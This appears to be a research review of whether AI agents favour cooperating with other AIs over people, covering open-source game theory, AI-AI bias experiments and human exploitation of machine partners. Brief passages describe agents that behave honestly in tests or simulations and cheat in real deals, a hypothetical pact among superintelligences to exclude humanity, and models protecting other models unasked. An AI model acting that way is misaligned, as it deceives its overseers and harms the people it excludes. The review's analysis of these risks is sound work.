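A program's results depend more on what it tries to prove than on how friendly it looks. Critch and his co-authors also studied CUPOD, which cooperates by default and defects only if it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, because the self-fulfilling statement is now that both will defect. Critch and his co-authors left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question for the proof system they use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program turns it into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DUPOC can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects, while CUPOD cooperates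 and gets 0.

A person playing against DUPOC is worse off than CUPOD's designer, who could at least submit a different program. DUPOC defects against any partner whose cooperation it can't prove, including a program that would have cooperated but whose code is too complicated to analyse. No proof search can show what a person will do, so DUPOC would get 3 with a copy of itself and no more than 1 with a sensible person, even though it has no bias against people. This is a pure case of premise 2. People who cooperate unconditionally would do even worse against PrudentBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues that cooperates with its own kind but defects against such people.

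Critch and his co-authors think that organisations could perhaps do something similar. Two companies could each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, let the other's representatives inspect their rules, culture and staff, and then sign a statement that both will cooperate. The statement would be circular in the same harmless way as the proof. It would be weaker than the proof, because managers can ignore company policy but a program can't ignore its code. Still, the idea suggests that groups of people can be legible to some degree.

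The programs can also be slow, because trying every possible proof in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and his co-authors note that two programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, so designers could supply likely proofs in advance. Duclaux and colleagues still consider the full search impractical. Instead of running the searches, they used the proof-checking software Lean to establish what their programs would do.

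### Seeing only part of the other program

Most agents will know something about each other but not everything. They may know who built the other agent, or have tested it with a few questions. Duclaux and his co-authors model this by giving each program a belief instead of the other program's text. The belief is a list of programs that the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each.

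A program then needs a rule for acting on its belief about which program the other player submitted. In their model, it works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, called its caution. Suppose an agent assigns 85% probability to a trustworthy program and 15% to one that always defects. The agent cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. If the other player has submitted the program that always defects, the less cautious agent gets a payoff of 0. Even a program that relies on proofs can be exploited under this uncertainty, because its proofs may be about a program the other player didn't submit.

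How much partial information helps depends on whether a player can cheat without changing what the other side sees. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the other side and takes any action they like, whatever the original program was and whatever they learn about the other side. Duclaux and his co-authors prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

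If both programs cooperate, each player gets 3. But A could replace her program with one that looks the same but defects. B's program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so A would get 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. This holds however much B knows about A's program, as long as none of that knowledge reveals what the program will do in this deal.

If B's agent tests A's agent with a hundred sample deals and A's agent behaves honestly in all of them, the result is reassuring only if A's agent can't tell the tests from the real deal. If it can, A could submit an agent that is honest in tests and cheats afterwards. A long record of good behaviour in small deals has the same weakness, because the agent could still cheat when a much larger deal comes along.

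To study cases between full transparency and none, Duclaux and his co-authors ran simulations with eight simple programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. The payoffs were 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended up cooperating fully.

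They then varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits. One kind of signal tended to mix up programs that behave alike, and the other tended to mix up programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

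| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more transparency, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

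These figures are weak evidence of how much real agents would need to know about each other, because the programs are toys and another set of programs could have different thresholds. A few of the outcomes in the table also assume one answer to an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs must be. If the other answer is correct, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Real agents, like these programs, can probably cooperate without reading each other perfectly, as long as what each one sees correlates closely enough with what the other will do.

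### How much detection is enough

A simpler calculation with the standard payoffs shows what this could mean for people. Suppose a player plans to defect. With probability q, the partner detects the plan beforehand and defects too; otherwise the partner cooperates. Defecting yields 1 with probability q and 5 with probability 1 − q, an average of 5 − 4q. Cooperating yields 3, so it does at least as well as defecting when q is at least 0.5.

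Suppose two AIs can each detect the other's planned defection with a probability of 0.8. Defecting would then bring 1.8 on average, so both do better by cooperating and getting 3. But if an AI can detect a person's planned defection with a probability of only 0.3, the person would get 3.8 on average by defecting, more than the 3 from cooperating. An AI that understands this won't rely on the person to cooperate, so both defect and get 1. An honest person also loses out, because the AI can't tell her from a dishonest one.

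The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the temptation to cheat. If defecting alone brought 3.5 instead of 5, the required q would fall to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2, and the person would be legible enough. Most everyday deals may be like this, because there is little to gain from cheating and people are at least partly readable. The AIs' advantage is greatest where there is a lot to gain from cheating.

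Wrongly suspecting honest players also makes cooperation harder. If the partner wrongly suspects an honest player with probability f and defects, cooperating yields only 3(1 − f), and the required q rises to 0.5 + 0.75f. An AI therefore gains nothing if it detects cheats merely by suspecting everyone. A pair of AIs with a q of 0.8 could still cooperate if they wrongly suspected each other 30% of the time, but not 50%.

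### When only one side is legible

People may eventually be able to read an AI that can't read them, for example by having an auditor inspect its code or by using another AI to examine it. If both sides act at the same time, this ability doesn't protect the person, so it doesn't make cooperation easier.

Suppose the person can read the AI's whole program, but the AI learns nothing about what the person plans to do. The AI's choice then can't depend on the person's. If the AI will cooperate, the person gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If it will defect, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She defects either way, so the AI's designer has no reason to let it cooperate. Both sides get 1, as they would if neither could read the other. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that in an equilibrium without random choices, a player whose deviations can't be detected always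 takes their best action given what the other side does.

Cooperation returns if the person moves first, the AI can see what she did, and its code commits it to do the same. The person reads the code and sees that she will get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates, and the AI does too. The AI doesn't need to know her character or intentions, because it can see her action. The commitment must be binding, because an AI that was free to choose after she had cooperated would get 5 by defecting, and she would know this in advance.

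The translator could use such an arrangement to sell her work to the manufacturer's agent. She would deliver the manual, and a program she had read beforehand would release the payment. The program can easily check that a file has arrived, but checking that the Polish is good is much harder. If it can't judge the quality, she could deliver poor work and still get paid, or the agent could reject good work. If the dilemma is over whether to keep a secret, the other side might not discover a breach until years later, if ever.

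A contract can take the place of reading each other's code, even if both sides move at once. Suppose a court imposes a fine of 2.5 for defecting. Defecting against a cooperative partner then brings 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from cooperating. Defecting against a partner who also defects brings −1.5 instead of 1, less than the 0 from cooperating alone. Any fine above 2 makes cooperation the better choice for both sides, whatever the other does. If the court catches only half the breaches, the fine has to be more than 4.

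Fines and legibility can also work together. The person whose planned defection an AI detects 30% of the time would get 3.8 on average by defecting, so a fine of just over 0.8 that she is certain to receive is enough to make her cooperate. People who are hard to read may need stronger contracts than AIs do. This is an ordinary disadvantage, since lenders already ask for more security from borrowers they know less about.

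People have used conditional commitments for a long time. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* counts legal contracts among them, since each party's commitment to honour a contract depends on the other's. It also gives the example of shops promising to match any competitor's price. Such a promise removes the reward for undercutting, and if all sellers make it, charging the monopoly price can become the best strategy for each. People can therefore use conditional commitments to collude too, without reading each other's minds.

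Observation and enforcement can thus replace legibility in ordinary trade, where the parties can see most breaches and a court will punish them, but not in agreements that no court would uphold, such as a secret price cartel, or between parties too powerful for any court. No court could enforce a pact among superintelligences to exclude humanity, so premise 2 still matters there, provided that the AIs can read each other.

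### Copies of the same model

Two agents might not need to read each other's code if they know they are alike. A copy might reason that its twin will choose as it does, as the opening section described. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) avoid the philosophical dispute over that reasoning by studying which agents people would choose to act for them. They can submit agents that cooperate with similar agents and defect against different ones. Before acting, each agent sees a single number that measures how differently the two make the decision at hand.

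In their simplest example, each player submits only a threshold, and their agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the agents always cooperate and each player gets 3.

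Now suppose A tries to cheat a little by lowering her threshold from 1 to 0.9. The thresholds then differ by 0.1, so her agent defects 20% of the time, which raises her payoff by 0.2. But B's agent also detects a larger difference and defects 10% of the time, which lowers A's payoff by 0.3. A ends up with 2.9, less than if she had stayed at 1. Cheating makes her agent less like B's, and B's agent responds to that difference whatever its cause.

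Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of similarity can support every outcome that full access to each other's code can. In experiments, they trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each side and mutual defection −5. When each network learned only to do its best against the other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

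The networks therefore had to learn to make use of their similarity. The extra training produced almost full cooperation, but the networks partly unlearned it when they began to train against each other. Today's language models have learned from far more varied material and might cooperate with their copies without special training. Experiments in which models are told they are playing against themselves are directly relevant to this question.

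This route to cooperation is open to many AI agents but few people, because the same model can run on both sides of a deal and a person has no copies. Two agents with the same weights may still decide very differently if their instructions differ, for example if the manufacturer tells its agent to pay as little as possible and the agency tells its own to charge as much as possible. One of them could also have instructions to cheat whenever it meets its own model, because it can expect the other agent to cooperate.

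The agents would also need to verify that they are alike. An agent can easily claim to run on a particular model, and a signed agent card does not prove the claim. Oesterheld and his co-authors suggest that a mediator could tell the agents how similar they are, or that agents might be able to see that the same code produced them both. A company that hosts both agents could confirm which model each one uses, but it would also have to disclose something about their instructions, which their owners may want to keep private.

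### How legible today's models are

Two AI agents that meet in a market today can read very little of each other. The A2A protocol does not expose their inner workings, and leading developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Even an agent with access to the weights would have trouble using them. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if two networks read each other, at least one must take in a network as large as itself, while modern networks are usually far larger than their inputs. In 2023 they knew of no project that had successfully trained general-purpose networks to do this.

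The weights are also very unlike the programs in the proofs. DUPOC is a few lines of code that specify what it will do and when. A language model is a huge collection of numbers, with nothing equivalent to a line of code for "cooperate if the other side does". Duclaux and colleagues hope that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will find features that other agents can use to predict a model's behaviour. They acknowledge that a large gap remains between their toy programs and real language models.

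Simulation is a more realistic option for models whose developers publish the weights. An agent could download its partner's model, describe the deal to it and see what it does. It would also need the partner's instructions and a record of what the partner has seen so far, because a different prompt can change a model's behaviour completely. If the model can tell that it is in a simulation, its owner could have it keep the deal there and break it in reality, and the simulation wouldn't reveal this. People can run published models too, so AI agents have no special access to each other, but neither people nor agents can test a human partner this way.

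An AI can also let others read how it will decide by handing the decision to a short program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand such programs. They gave the models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

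If o4-mini's errors fell evenly on both kinds of program, it would detect a defector with probability 0.88 and wrongly suspect a cooperator with probability 0.12. This would be more than enough for cooperation, since by the calculation above q would need to be only 0.59. However, those strategies were not written to fool a reader. In a second experiment, language models wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after seeing their opponent's code. Models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, which is mildly reassuring, though all the players used the same model, Kimi K2.

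Such a program binds an AI only if the AI can't override it. If the manufacturer's agent submits a program to make a payment but keeps control of the bank account itself, the agency learns little from reading the program. The agent would have to put the money where only the program can release it. Blockchains and escrow services make this possible for payments. Promises such as keeping a secret or not building a competing product are much harder to enforce this way, because no short program controls everything the agent might do.

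People can use short programs in the same way. The translator could put her own deposit under a program's control, ask an AI to check the other side's code, and get the same protection as the agency. She would give up the freedom to change her mind, but so would the agent. If this is how AIs come to make binding commitments, premise 2 is false for anyone who can afford such help and is willing to let a program decide. It would hold only for commitments that depend on reading the AI itself, which require access that rival companies have good reason to refuse. Agents within a single company could get that access much sooner, but agents that share an owner usually have less reason to cheat each other.

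## Whether AI agents favour other AIs

An AI agent might choose an AI partner even when a human one is just as cheap and trustworthy. This is AI-AI bias, the first half of premise 3. In some experiments, language models strongly preferred products and job applicants that an AI had described. But models often rate a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written. The models therefore seem to prefer the way AI writes, so people may get the same advantage by having an AI write for them.

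### Taste, inference and style

Suppose the translator and the agency offer the same price and delivery date, and the manufacturer's agent still picks the agency. The agent may prefer AI partners, even when it knows that the translator's work is just as good. It may instead know little about either seller and expect AI translators to make fewer mistakes on average. Or it may rate the agency's offer more highly because it is in the smooth, orderly prose that language models produce, without considering who wrote it.

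The translator's options depend on why the agent favours other AIs. If it expects worse work from a human, she can show it a record of good work. If it is responding to the style of her offer, she can have a language model rewrite the offer. If it simply prefers to deal with AIs, she can do little except hide that she is human.

Each explanation also needs a separate test. Researchers can test whether agents prefer the style of AI text by changing only the prose and naming no author, and whether they respond to the label by changing only the label. If researchers also show each seller's past performance, agents have less to infer about the seller, so any remaining preference is more likely to be a taste for AI sellers.

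### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, varied the prose without naming its author. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a competing description of each. For a product, the model received the title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human text. For a paper, it received everything except the abstract and wrote a new abstract of roughly the same length. For a film, it received only the title and the year.

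A model then saw both descriptions and recommended one product, one paper for a literature review, or one film to buy. Models often favour whichever option comes first, and GPT-4 did so in 73% of its film choices. The researchers presented each pair in both orders so that this habit wouldn't favour the human or the AI text, but it can still make a preference look weaker than it is. A model that picks the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, picks the AI text only 58% of the time overall.

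The AI-written descriptions might be better than the human-written ones, so 13 research assistants also chose between them without knowing who had written which. Six of the assistants judged each kind of item.

| Items | Author of the AI text | Models chose AI text | People chose AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
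| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and his co-authors reason that if GPT-4's abstracts really made papers look more useful, people should have noticed this too. They therefore treat the rate at which people chose those abstracts as the most that quality can explain. People chose them 61% of the time and the models 78%, so the researchers attribute the difference of 17 percentage points to bias. The gap was largest for products, where people preferred the human-written descriptions, and it disappeared for films that GPT-3.5 had described.

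This reasoning holds only if the human assistants judged quality at least as well as the models did. Thirteen people are a small sample, and someone comparing dozens of abstracts may miss details that a model picks up. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary. The film pairs may also have differed in more than style, because a model that knew only a film's title and year could write a summary with different content.

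Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers have the same problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may pick its own answers because it is biased or because they are the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, using questions the judge got wrong. The test compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Only the difference counts as self-preference, since a judge can make mistakes on hard questions without favouring itself.

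Even if all of the gap is bias, the experiment doesn't show how much it would cost a human seller. Both descriptions were of the same item, so a slight preference could have decided nearly every pair. One agent might switch to the translator for a discount of one euro and another only for 50 euros, yet they would look equally biased in this experiment. To measure the cost, researchers would have to vary the price until the agent chose each seller half the time.

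The models may also have been reacting to hints of the writer's class, race or nationality, which human prose sometimes contains and AI prose mostly doesn't, rather than to AI writing as such. Laurito and his co-authors can't rule this out. If so, the bias would most disadvantage groups that already face discrimination.

Those experiments only tested models from 2024 or earlier. Later experiments used newer models, but the ones below mostly change the label instead of the prose, so they don't show whether today's agents would still prefer AI-written product descriptions.

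### Job applications

Models may also read other models' writing in hiring, where applicants use AI to write their CVs and employers use it to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, last revised in June 2026, Xu, Li and Jiang started with 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. Nine language models each read the CVs with their opening summaries removed and wrote new ones. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without seeing the rest of the CV, and picked the stronger one.

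The researchers measured self-preference as the percentage of pairs in which a model picked its own summary minus the percentage in which it picked the human one. GPT-4o's gap was 98%, so it picked its own summary about 99 times in 100. Adjusting for features such as length, tone, grammar and how well the summary matched the rest of the CV reduced the gap to 82%, which corresponds to picking its own summary 91% of the time. Six of the nine models had adjusted gaps between 67% and 82%, while the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had no significant preference.

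Eighteen people also judged some of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these people thought the human-written one was better. This makes quality a less likely explanation than in the study of products and films, though only three people judged each kind of comparison. The preference also remained when models only polished the applicant's own summary, as many applicants ask them to do, with an adjusted gap of 47% to 69% for the same six models.

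The preference was much weaker between two AI-written summaries. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 18%. None of these preferences was significant when the researchers adjusted using human judgements of quality instead. If a model favoured only its own work, it would have preferred that work to another model's as strongly as to a person's. Most of the effect therefore probably comes from something that AI-written summaries have in common.

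Self-recognition may still play a part. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own answers more when they correctly identified them as their own. Familiar wording did not fully explain this, because some self-preference remained among answers the judge found similarly predictable. But the judges may also have been more likely to identify good answers as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by changing only the label. Judges gave an average score of about 4.9 to items labelled as their own and 4.5 to items labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced them.

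Xu and colleagues also simulated the effect on applicants in 24 occupations. In each round, a model picked four finalists from ten CVs. Five candidates each had two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with the model's own. Without bias, each kind would get two of the four places on average. Instead, the shortlisting rate was 23 to 60 percentage points higher for CVs with the model's own summary, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

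The simulation is closer to a real market because the candidates differed, so a strong candidate's human-written CV could beat a weak candidate's AI-written one. Some human-written CVs passed the screening, which suggests that style did not outweigh everything else. However, the models made the whole decision, whereas real employers may also have a recruiter read the applications. Every AI-written summary also came from the same model that did the screening, and real applicants rarely know which model an employer uses.

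Xu and his co-authors tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to judge only the content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. In the other, they had two small models with little self-preference vote alongside the large one.

| Adjusted gap in favour of the model's own summary | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the author | 61% | 30% | 60% |
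| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote may be less effective than it looks. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have overruled the large model a quarter of the time, and this alone would have halved the gap. Much of the improvement could therefore be noise, which makes screening fairer to human writers but less accurate. The instruction doesn't have this drawback and costs nothing, but it left GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 strongly biased.

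### When the model knows who the author is

Language models judge a literary text less favourably when it is labelled as AI-written, the opposite of what we would expect if they favoured AI authors. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 told the story in the same styles as the 30 passages, and 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions fitted each style better.

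| Labels | Models chose AI text | People chose AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels raised the AI text's share by 34.3 percentage points among models and 13.7 among people, so the models were much more biased towards human authors. For the passage in Cockney dialect, models chose GPT-4's version 23% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 90% of the time when it was labelled as a human author's. Their reasons also changed. One model praised the phonetic spelling in the human version when the labels were correct, while another called the same text "nearly incomprehensible" when they were swapped. The bias was about as strong with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

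The top row of the table is also evidence against a general preference for AI style. Without labels, the models chose AI text about half the time, slightly less often than people did. By Laurito et al.'s standard, this is not AI-AI bias. In a larger experiment with texts from 14 models, the rate without labels was 54.5%, far below the 89% for product descriptions. AI prose may have an advantage in advertisements and CVs, where readers want clear and complete information, but not in literary experiments.

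Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, found a similar bias with four models and three Italian short stories. The models rated the same story higher when the label named a human author, or a human working with an AI, than when it named an AI alone.

Many readers value literature partly because a person wrote it, and models may have learned this from what people write. Authorship labels may matter less in other fields. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked people and models to assess online comments that contained logical fallacies. The labels affected people's judgements more than those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stayed fairly stable.

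A manufacturer's agent would choose a translator based on results, so a test with known track records is closer to its situation. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. For example, a cardiologist and an algorithm predicted which patients had heart disease. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the researchers varied which was more accurate. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them.

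The expert was the better predictor in half the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on the expert and the algorithm about equally often. In mid-2024, eight models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. They chose it about 70% of the time when predicting student performance and 53% of the time for heart disease, where they chose the cardiologist 35% of the time and otherwise stated no preference. Several models often bet on the algorithm even when its record was much worse, which is hard to explain as a sensible inference. Yet when the researchers asked for trust ratings without showing any record, all eight models rated human experts higher on average, so these ratings are a poor guide to how a model will choose.

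The researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. These were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their remaining lean towards algorithms was no longer quite statistically significant. Their trust ratings, however, had shifted towards the algorithm. They now rated it above the expert more often than below, although the average gap was close to zero. Better reasoning seems to have removed most of the bias when the models could see the evidence. Newer agents may still favour algorithms when they know nothing about either seller, which would most hurt newcomers without a track record.

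An agent could also treat AIs as its own group and people as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, using a classic experiment from social psychology. They split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between members. In one version, an agent could give two recipients 12 points each, or take a point from one for every extra point it gave the other. When only one recipient belonged to the agent's own group, agents gave that recipient about 15 points and the other about 9, on average.

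When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, this favouritism disappeared and the agents divided the points about equally. If the agents preferred AI partners, they should have favoured their own group at least as much as before. Wang and his co-authors think the models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only while an agent believes it is dealing with people. The points were worth nothing, so agents with a real budget might behave differently.

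### People who write with AI

In the studies of product descriptions and CVs, language models favoured AI-written text, whoever sent it. If the translator had a language model rewrite her offer, the manufacturer's agent would probably rate it about as highly as the agency's. The bias may therefore disadvantage people who write without AI, rather than people in general. Laurito and colleagues likewise write that AI-assisted humans would share the unfair advantage.

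They use "gate tax" to mean the price of access to a model good enough to write for you. In their experiments, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and GPT-3.5's only 66%. If better models keep giving a larger advantage, people who can afford only a weak one would be chosen less often. But in the hiring study, which leading model was used mattered much less than whether one was used at all. The tax may therefore be small wherever a good model is cheap, and the disadvantage would fall mainly on people who can't use AI or refuse to.

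Laurito and his co-authors also describe a more speculative future in which companies keep the best models for their own agents. People could then no longer buy the style that agents prefer, and agents might gradually come to do business mostly with each other.

Competition gives buyers a reason to correct the bias. If the translator is 10 euros cheaper than the agency and just as good, a manufacturer whose agent picks the agency because of its prose pays more for every manual than a rival with a fairer agent. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition, the effects of employers' discrimination fade over time for this reason. Laurito and his co-authors reply that later models of imperfect markets allow discrimination to last. The manufacturer may never notice the problem, because it sees only the offer its agent chose.

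A bias can also create the facts that seem to justify it. If the translator loses enough jobs to AI-written offers, she will have less money for training and software and fewer references to show. Agents that had rejected her offers because of their style could then correctly infer that she is the riskier choice, and better prose would no longer help her.

### The secret handshake

AI agents could also use a shared style to recognise each other and cooperate. In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson analysed this kind of recognition in an evolutionary model he called the secret handshake.

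Suppose that everyone in a population defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gets 1. A few newcomers give a signal when they meet someone, cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal, and defect against everyone else. If they make up a tenth of the population and meet others at random, they get 3 from mutual cooperation a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. The others still get 1. If more successful strategies spread, the newcomers will take over. They never exploit the others, who fall behind because they miss out on cooperation.

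The handshake is vulnerable because others can learn it. An imitator who gives the signal and then defects gets 5 against each newcomer, who gets 0. Imitators always do better than the agents they deceive, so they spread until everyone defects again. Cooperation can then return only with a new signal that the imitators don't yet know.

Imitators are a problem only when they can gain by cheating. A handshake can therefore help agents coordinate indefinitely, for example on a message format, even if it can't sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

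AI agents would fit the model if they could recognise each other, if they treated each other better than they treat people, and if developers or customers kept and copied the agents that benefited. The last condition is plausible because developers do copy successful agents. The evidence that agents treat each other better is mixed. The agents in the points experiment stopped favouring their own group when the others were human, but *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes act to protect another model without being asked.

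For the handshake to last, it would also need a signal that cheats can't copy. AI prose is easy to copy, because both the translator and a swindler can produce it with a chatbot. Requiring fast replies would exclude people who type their own messages, but dishonest agents reply as fast as honest ones, and their owners can sign agent cards too.

The program CliqueBot compares another program's whole code with its own and cooperates only if the two are identical, which ensures that the other program will cooperate too. Agents that can't read each other's code would still need contracts, deposits or reputations to secure cooperation, as people do.

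## How people treat AI partners

The second half of premise 3 concerns whether people show a machine penalty, meaning that they cooperate or give less when they believe their partner is a machine. If they do, an AI agent gets less from people than a human would, which makes other AIs more attractive partners, even to an agent with no AI-AI bias. Experiments have found a clear penalty in some games and little or none in others.

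People might treat machines worse because they expect machines to defect, in which case defecting is a sensible precaution. They might expect a machine to cooperate but feel no guilt about taking advantage of it. Or they might think that nobody loses when they cheat a machine, because it has no use for money. A record of good behaviour would reassure people who expect defection, and people who think nobody loses might stop cheating if they learned that a person receives the machine's earnings. People who feel no guilt about exploiting a machine could continue to do so in both cases.

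### Expecting cooperation and exploiting it

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people, designed to separate the fear of defection from the willingness to exploit. Participants knew whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI, and the researchers asked what they expected that partner to do. The AI made each choice as often as people did in the same game.

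The largest difference appeared in the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. 75% of second players shared with a person, but only 34% shared with an AI. They already knew that their partner had cooperated, so fear of defection can't explain the difference.

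| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (last choice) | 43% | 22% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 59% of participants expected a person to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. Karpus and his co-authors use the term "algorithm exploitation" for this greater readiness to take advantage of a cooperative machine.

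The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100, but the partner gets nothing. Most people cooperated with the AI, so they seem to exploit machines for their own gain rather than to beat them.

In the Reciprocity game, the partner took a risk purely for the participant's benefit, and the participant then chose between sharing the reward equally and keeping all of it. People who kept everything felt significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI. This supports the guilt explanation, although people who cared less about the AI for some other reason would also have reported less guilt.

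The evidence is stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. For those two, the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and both results would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) found that 402 people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma did not cooperate significantly less overall with partners labelled as AI (47.8% of the time) than with partners labelled as human (50.7%). But when participants defected, they were more often exploiting a partner they thought would cooperate if that partner was an AI. They had expected cooperation in 41% of defections against AI, compared with 30% of those against humans.

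Journalists in one newsroom talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away stock. Some of them may only have wanted to see whether they could, so the episode is weak evidence that people treat AI partners worse than human ones. It does show that exploiting an agent can harm people, because the stock's owner lost what the agent gave away.

### When a person receives the earnings

In follow-up experiments, Karpus and his co-authors told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the Trust game, though an institution is a less sympathetic victim than a person. They cooperated more in Chicken than in the first experiments, but the researchers ran these sessions during the COVID-19 pandemic and thought that people had become more cautious and cooperative in general.

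*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) tested how people treat a machine that plays for a real person. In one-shot games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people were as likely to cooperate with the artificial agent as with a human. When the game ran for a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate, even though a human stood to lose. The belief that nobody loses therefore can't fully explain why people cooperate less with machines. The one-shot result also adds to the doubts about how general this penalty is.

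### Bargaining in threes

In a two-player game, a person can treat an AI badly but can't replace it with someone else. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) therefore studied groups of three, in which any two players could make a deal without the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen labelled each opponent as either human or AI. Players didn't know their own label, so any difference in earnings had to come from how the others responded to it.

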